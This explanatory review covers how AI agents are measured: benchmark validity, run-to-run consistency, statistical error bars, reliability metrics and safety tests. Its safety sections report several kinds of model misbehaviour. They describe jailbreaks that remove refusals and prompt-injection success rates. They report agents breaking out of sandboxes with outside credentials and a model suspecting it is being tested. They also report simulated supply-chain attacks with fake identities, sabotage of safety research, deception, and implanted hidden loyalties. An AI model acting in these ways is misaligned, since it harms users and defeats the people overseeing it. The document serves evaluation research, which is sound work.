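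At the time, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. The merge study makes it somewhat less surprising, because if maintainers would send back about half of the patches that pass the tests, developers have to spend time finding and fixing the problems in them. The developers' mistaken belief also suggests that surveys asking people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

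METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that AI now speeds developers up but doesn't establish it. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR regards these estimates as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. The trial therefore probably lost the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the true speedup is likely to be larger than estimated. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

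### Whether rankings carry over to new tasks

A buyer can sometimes reasonably trust a ranking of agents even if the scores themselves may be too high or too low. The Center for AI Safety's model judge greatly overstated how many projects the newest agents completed, but it ranked the agents in almost the same order as the human evaluators did. But rankings can also fail when agents face tasks that their developers haven't seen.

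Patel and colleagues discuss a competition between 149 teams whose agents worked on industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers later scored them on a hidden set. To compare the two rankings, the paper uses Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between team $i$'s places in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of teams. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

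On the planning track, with 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69, so teams that did well in public mostly did well on the hidden tasks. Scores still fell by 11.3 points on average. The public scores took only eight distinct values, so many teams tied. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking could have been moderately useful or misleading. Patel and colleagues say in their introduction that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment, which is a stronger claim than these results support. They also cite an earlier analysis of six varied benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

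One proposal is to judge a benchmark by its predictive validity, meaning the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. It includes three increasingly hard tests. In the first, evaluators set aside some of the benchmark's tasks at random and check whether the ranking on the rest holds for them. In the second, they rank agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and check the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. In the third, they reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details. None of these changes should affect an agent that really solved the original task.

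The proposal also includes a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}} - \gamma\,\text{IQR}(Y_c).$$

$\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's mean score on the benchmark, $\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}}$ measures how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\text{IQR}(Y_c)$ is the spread of the middle half of its task scores. Patel and colleagues haven't yet chosen the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ or tested the formula. The last term could penalize improvement on pass-or-fail tasks, where the spread is 0 if an agent passes fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the tasks, and 1 in between. An agent that improved from 20% to 50% would receive the full penalty and could end up with a lower overall score than before.

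They also say what results would make them give up their position, which position papers rarely do, but one of their tests is easy to pass. It requires the top ten agents under the new score and the top ten by mean score to overlap by less than 0.85, where overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists differ by a single agent, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, which would count as support for their position.

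The larger limitation is that all three tests use more benchmark tasks. A ranking could stay the same across chillers, pumps and reworded questions and still not predict which agents' work an engineer would accept. Evaluators could check this by having the intended users review a sample of each agent's work, then comparing the ranking by acceptance rate with the ranking by benchmark score. METR's merge study has both kinds of data, but for only five models. With so few, the relationship between the two rankings would be statistically distinguishable from chance only if they were identical or exactly opposite.

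## Consistency across repeated runs

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same instructions and starting state. Most published scores come from a single run per task, so they depend partly on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight coding models ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A published gain of two or three points could therefore be due to chance rather than a better agent.

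In theory, a temperature of zero makes a model pick the most likely token every time, but the scores still varied. Servers process many requests in parallel, which changes how they round numbers and can change which token the model picks. One different token early in a run can lead the agent to a different solution. The lower temperature also made one agent worse, with DeepSWE-preview's average falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the scaffolds.

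Results on single tasks vary much more between runs than averages do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run can't show which successes the agent would repeat.

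### Passing once and passing every time

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Programmers use pass@k when they can generate several solutions and use tests to find one that works. The original τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where a later success doesn't make up for an earlier mistake. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

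If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$).

Evaluators don't know $p$. They have $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ succeeded, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

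then average over all tasks. The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, so $n$ must be at least $k$. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs and 9 ways to choose eight successful ones, which gives an estimate of 0.20.

The estimate is right on average, even though that value looks too low for an agent with a 90% success rate. Such an agent succeeds in all ten runs about 35% of the time and then gets an estimate of 100%, which balances the low estimates from other sets of ten. Computing $(c/n)^8$ would give about 55% on average, while the agent's actual chance of succeeding in all eight runs is 43%.

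Two agents with the same average score can differ widely on measures of consistency. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half averages 50%, as does an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task, but only the first gets the same results on every run.

| | Always solves the same half | Succeeds at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
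| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

An airline would probably prefer an agent that always solves the same half of its requests to one that solves a random half each time, because it could find out which requests the first agent handles and send the rest to its staff. The random agent is more useful to a programmer with good tests, who can rerun it on the same task until a solution passes.

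Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. With a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it could do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times.

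The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one run on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra.

Some strong models lose little when they have to succeed repeatedly. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested long sequences of calls to online services. The leading models' pass^5 scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini's was 26.3 points below. Claude Opus 5's drop of 19 points in Li and colleagues' test is partly due to the larger k, since pass^k can only fall as k grows. That test also used simulated customers whose messages vary between runs, which may have made consistent success harder.

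pass^k doesn't forecast how many customers an agent will fail. If a thousand customers each make one request, the average success rate already gives the expected number of failures. pass^k is more useful when the same job recurs, such as a nightly update of accounts, or when a company wants identical requests to get identical treatment.

### Error bars on an agent's score

Repeated runs reduce one source of uncertainty, but the choice of tasks is another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of tasks that its designers could have used. For $M$ independent tasks with one pass-or-fail run each and an average score $\bar{s}$, the standard error is

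$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{M}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

With $N$ runs per task, the uncertainty has two parts. Let $\rho$ be the agent's chance of success on a given task and $\tau^2$ the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive

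$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)}.$$

Running each task more times reduces only the variance between runs of the same task, $E[\rho(1-\rho)]/N$, and leaves the variance between tasks, $\tau^2$, unchanged. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $\tau^2 = 1/12$ and $E[\rho(1-\rho)] = 1/6$. A benchmark of 50 such tasks has a standard error of 7.1 points with one run per task, 4.8 with five, and 4.1 with an unlimited number. For the same computing budget, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating them does. A hundred tasks with one run each give a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.8 for fifty tasks with two runs each.

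All this assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that if only the tasks in the benchmark matter, enough runs can make the error as small as desired. But running the benchmark more times cannot correct for unrepresentative tasks.

The share of variance that comes from differences between runs, rather than between tasks, differs across tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance for one agent was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs, so runs accounted for about 22% of the total. Wiedmann and colleagues' figure for their four scientific tasks was 54%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses 64 runs per question to measure the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance between tasks.

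Tasks that share an environment can make these formulas too optimistic. If ten airline tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, an agent that misreads the clause may fail all ten, and the evaluator has learned little more than one task would have shown. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\ne j}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})},$$

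where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on task $i$ in group $c$. The added term is positive when tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Both will tend to fail the hard tasks, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. If $r$ is the correlation between their scores across tasks, the standard error of the gap is

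$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Suppose a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified lists one agent at 80% and another at 78%, with one run on each of the 500 tasks. Their standard errors are 1.79 and 1.85 points. If the correlation between their results on each task is 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 1.82 points, and the 95% interval for the leader's advantage runs from -1.6 to 5.6 points, so readers can't tell from these scores which agent is better. With the same scores and correlation, it would take about 1,600 tasks for the interval to exclude zero. The real interval is probably wider, because the 500 tasks come from just 12 software projects.

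Pairing also helps developers see how a change affects an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests over repeated runs, because pass^k can stay the same while the agent becomes more reliable on some tasks and less reliable on others.

A leaderboard with many agents will show some large gaps by chance. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, so a 5% significance test would find about five differences even if all the agents were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons. In *APIFlow-Bench*, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest pass^5 of 19 equally consistent models by about seven points, even before any correction for shared environments.

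### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Succeeding repeatedly under identical conditions is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, meaning whether an agent can tell when it is likely to have failed. They also measure how often agents break rules and how serious the violations are, but keep those scores separate so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster.

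The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after Amazon's audit. The GAIA tasks involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs varied the conditions by paraphrasing each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations, by making some tool calls fail, or by changing field names and date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

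For consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share $q$ of runs that succeeded on a task and give the task a score of

$$(2q-1)^2.$$

The agent's overall score, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has $q = 0.8$ and scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$ on that task. Three successes give 0.04, while five successes or five failures give 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, explains that an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will still score 0.2 on average with only five runs, because some sets of five will have uneven results by chance.

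Consistency also covers how an agent works and what resources it uses. One measure compares the mix of actions in each pair of runs, another compares the order of those actions, and others track how much cost and time vary. The agents tested usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Their use of computing power varied widely on the GAIA benchmark.

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9. On the tracker, scores for paraphrased instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most models score close to 1 for faults and format changes, although the fault test may have been too easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries each of those calls up to three times,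 with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls would therefore return an error to the agent.

Predictability has two components that are easy to confuse. Calibration is good if an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is good if the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The overall predictability score, which the researchers call the Brier score, combines both. It is the average over all tasks of

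$$1-(f-y)^2,$$

where $f$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Reporting 90% confidence earns 0.99 for a correct result and 0.19 for a wrong one.

### Small gains in reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability (the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and outcomes remained inconsistent on both. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

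How much reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent on the tracker scores 0.69 for reliability with 16.7% accuracy, and the most reliable scores 0.87 with 74.6% accuracy, so the reliability gain looks small. But the most reliable agent has 70% fewer failures and is 58% closer to a perfect reliability score, so the two gains are more similar than the raw numbers suggest. The reliability measures also partly depend on accuracy. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than an agent with 66.5% accuracy, because consistent failure counts as consistency. Accuracy also affects the Brier score. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.79 if that rate is 70% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even though in both cases it cannot tell its failures from its successes.

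Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do, and that they used one scaffold for each. The choice of measures and the decision to weight them equally are subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

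An overall score of 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will operate without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence that still applies to the current system. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't meet this standard, and offer them as interim measures while the field works out those definitions.

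### Would enough accuracy make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater accuracy ensures reliability only when accuracy is nearly perfect. An agent that never fails is consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time, but researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so measured accuracy tends to stay below that level. Two equally accurate agents can then fail in very different ways, and a company can put safeguards around failures that always occur on the same kind of task.

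In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that extrapolating their results linearly would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

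Average scores are a better guide to consistency for some kinds of work than for others. On the tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, the leading models score only slightly lower when they have to succeed five times in a row, so their average scores give a buyer most of the information that repeated runs would. In Li and colleagues' test of business tasks, however, even the leading agent failed at least once on more than half the tasks.

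### Agents that make the same mistake every time

An agent that behaves consistently across runs may still be wrong each time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recorded whether the agent submitted a patch and whether the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five patches, all failing |
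|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and every patch failed. Those tasks account for 95 of its 139 failed runs (68%). $C_{\text{out}}$ gives each of them the maximum score of 1. A company that only monitored whether the agent finished would have seen no problem on these tasks. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often submitted nothing. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in passing runs is less certain because the intervals around their scores overlap (42% to 56% for Gemini and 36% to 52% for GPT-5).

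In one task, the Astropy software silently converts a certain kind of table column, and the correct repair removes the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs, in about seven steps. Checking whether either agent's patches agreed across runs would only have made the wrong repair look more trustworthy.

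Mehta argues that such agents usually settle on one misreading of the problem. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the Astropy case. GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had a textual similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. But patches for the same bug would tend to edit the same code even if their mistakes differed. Some of the failures may also come from faulty tests in the benchmark, most likely on the eight tasks that no model solved.

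Asking the agents to explain the bug and their plan before editing hardly helped. GPT-5's pass rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. Mehta also gave the agents ten bugs that were already fixed, along with the original bug reports, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Each of the four models still edited the code in at least 60% of runs.

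## Measuring safety risk

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent poses a very different risk when it fails by deleting an entire branch of a project than when it fails because of a small syntax error. Both count equally as failures in a success rate, which also may not reflect harm that an agent causes while completing its task. Evaluators therefore test safety separately.

"Agent safety" covers at least four questions: whether the agent carries out harmful requests, whether outsiders can redirect it, whether it breaks rules during legitimate tasks, and whether it pursues aims that nobody gave it. The answers can differ for the same agent. An airline agent might refuse to help a caller steal another passenger's air miles, yet follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. An agent that resists both might still change bookings without checking who is calling.

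### Harmful requests

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 openly malicious requests in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. They expanded these to 440 tasks by leaving out details or adding hints. Each request requires two to eight simulated tools. Searches return prepared pages and no emails are sent, so running the tasks harms nobody.

In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a false passport by email. The grader checks whether the agent called the necessary tools, called them in the right order, and wrote to the right address. A model judge decides only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent gets partial credit for each check it passes. The harm score is the average credit over all harmful tasks, including those the agent refused. Another judge checks all of the agent's messages for a refusal, because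 agents sometimes refuse only after several tool calls. The refusal rate is the share of tasks in which this judge finds one.

Refusal rates help explain harm scores. In 2024, GPT-4o mini had a harm score of 62.5% and refused 22% of requests, while Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% and refused 1.1%. If refused runs earn almost no credit, the two models earned about 80% and 83% of the credit on the requests they attempted, so most of the gap between their harm scores came from refusals rather than a difference in ability.

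Each harmful task also has a harmless version, which shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse. The harmless version of the passport task asks the agent to report a lost passport to a consulate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first had a harm score of 13.5% and refused 85.2% of requests. When the researchers used an attack designed to overcome refusals, its harm score rose to 68.7% and its refusal rate fell to 16.7%. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions. Its original harm score was low because it refused most requests, and the attack removed most of those refusals without making the agent less competent.

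Andriushchenko and colleagues regard their scores as only a proxy for harm, because simulated tools make the tasks easier and less realistic than real crimes. A malicious user can also attempt a task more than once. When the researchers attacked GPT-4o five times on each task and kept the highest score, its average rose from 70.7% to 83.7%.

Those models are now obsolete, and developers test newer ones with their own sets of malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from 2026, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It still helped with harmless security work and work that could serve either defence or attack.

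### Attacks by outsiders

In a prompt injection, a third party attacks an honest user's agent by putting instructions into material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. They report three measures:

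- Usefulness is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The last two percentages don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent under attack may achieve neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work may be satisfied with that outcome. In 2024, attacks lowered most models' usefulness by 10 to 25 percentage points.

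Fixed checks on the environment determine the scores. The researchers avoided model judges because text that hijacks an agent might also hijack a model that reads the log. But fixed checks can miss attacks that partly succeed. One attacker goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information. No attack on GPT-4o achieved both, so the success rate was 0%, even though the agent often did one of the two.

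The 629 cases also provide less information than 629 independent cases would. The office suite supplies 240 of them but has only six attacker goals, so an agent that always rejects one goal is safe in 40 cases. Miller's correction for tasks that share a feature would widen the error bars.

An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The model was probably easy to redirect in some situations and very hard to redirect in others, so nobody could have calculated the 63% from the single-attempt rate.

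Rates for newer models are much lower. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports on a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks may have differed from those used on Opus 4.5, so the size of the improvement since then is uncertain.

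The result also depends on the software around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a browser test in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. With the safeguards on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, attacks on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only 0.93% of the time, although Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's test.

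The 3.7% and 0.93% can't be shares of the 129 scenarios, because neither corresponds to a whole number of them. They are probably shares of individual attempts, in which case the share of scenarios where at least one attack worked could be higher. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, a true rate of about 2% would still be plausible despite the zero. Real attackers will also adapt to the safeguards.

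### Rules broken during honest work

An agent can also do harm when nobody wants it to. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. For example, an agent must ask before it deletes a customer record, and it must not invent a bank account number to complete an expense form. Some rules conflict with the user's wishes. If company policy requires new code repositories to be private, the agent must not create a public one, even if the user asks.

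The main measure, completion under policy, gives credit only if the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[V_t = 0].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of violations. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with more than five, while completion regardless of violations hardly changed.

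A completion-under-policy score of 15% could come from an agent that completes 15% of tasks and never breaks a rule, or from one that completes 90% and breaks rules in five sixths of those. The plain completion rate distinguishes the two. Completion under policy also doesn't measure harm in failed runs. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's record and then gives up scores zero, the same as an agent that never starts.

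Levy and colleagues therefore also report a risk ratio for each type of rule, which is the number of violations divided by the number of rules of that type. This includes violations whether or not the agent finished the task. But the denominator includes rules that the agent had no chance to break because it never reached the relevant page. A fairer denominator would be the number of times the agent had a chance to break a rule of that type.

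The score also depends on how many attempts must succeed. Agents received credit if any of three attempts succeeded, which is lenient for a measure of safety. When all three had to succeed without a violation, the agents scored between 2% and 5%.

More recent tests give agents stronger reasons to break a rule. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated space the agent is supposed to stay inside. In most of them, the agent could complete the task only by escaping. The table shows how often Anthropic's models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

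| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The denominator is better than the one in the risk ratio, because nearly every scenario gave the agent a chance to break the rule. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so lack of skill probably isn't why it stayed inside. But it more often voiced suspicion of being tested than earlier Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

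A model that scores zero on one such test can still act unsafely in another. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, compares two sets of results for Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's system card (the safety report that comes with a model) also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different situations.

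### Aims that nobody gave the agent

The first three kinds of test start from a known request, attacker's goal or rule. Evaluators have no such starting point for aims that an agent might pursue on its own, so they have to search for them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates the search with three models. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls over many turns, while the target model responds. Finally, a judge model reads and rates the conversation.

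In the first release of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The audits elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make it harder for the target model to recognise a test.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) scores models on such conversations, using GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Each model went through 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns, with 100 seeds for each of 15 types of failure. The judge rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its ratings. The original GPT-4.1 scored 2.82, and four versions with further training scored between 2.91 and 3.04. Because scores cluster by type of failure, the 1,500 audits are not independent. The paper therefore claims only that its way of filtering training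 data did better than discarding half of the data, not that it did better than leaving the data alone.

An average like 2.8 can also result from very different behaviour. Nearly every conversation might have been mildly worrying, or four in five might have received the best rating, 1, and one in five the worst, 10. The share of conversations above a chosen rating would distinguish these cases.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's developers found absolute scores to be unstable across the standard mix of seeds, while relative scores, which compare models, remain informative. Researchers choose seeds to provoke bad behaviour, so an average over them doesn't estimate how often the agent will misbehave in real use. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that Petri began as a tool for finding harmful scenarios and that others later extended it to measure their frequency. The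 paper also finds that an auditor's success at eliciting a behaviour can depend on the background material it receives.

*When No Benchmark Exists* tested whether the ratings detect real differences between models by running Petri 2.0 on small models, some of them altered so that they no longer refused requests. The "concerning" rating separated the altered models from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. This is encouraging, but removing a model's refusals is a large and obvious change, and hidden aims are harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. Because the researchers know which behaviour each model has, they can count how many an audit misses, which isn't possible with ordinary models.

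Developers now use audits like these to compare new models. Anthropic's internal version runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 written scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. To compare models from different companies, Anthropic has used 362 seeds and averaged the ratings of three judges from different developers, which reduces the effect of any one judge favouring related models, according to *Petri*. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the internal audit, and later reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1.

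These overall scores don't isolate the fourth question. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 puts harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse under the same heading, so a model could get a bad rating by obeying a malicious user, without any aim of its own. Targeted tests are clearer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. How alarming that is depends on the absolute rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a very different response than a rise from 10% to 70%.

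### Whether simulated failures are real

Petri's auditor invents the results of the target's tool calls, so some of the failures it finds might not occur with real tools. Ruan et al. (2024) had checked for this problem in an earlier system, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. They used a language model to simulate 36 sets of high-stakes tools instead of building each one. In the example on their *ToolEmu poster*, a user asks the agent to pay the monthly rent, and the agent sends the money to the wrong account.

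Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world. The automatic evaluator found failures in 23.9% of cases for the safest agent. If the same share of those were valid, the agent's true failure rate would be about 16%, but the share may differ between agents. This estimate also leaves out failures that the evaluator missed, which would raise the rate.

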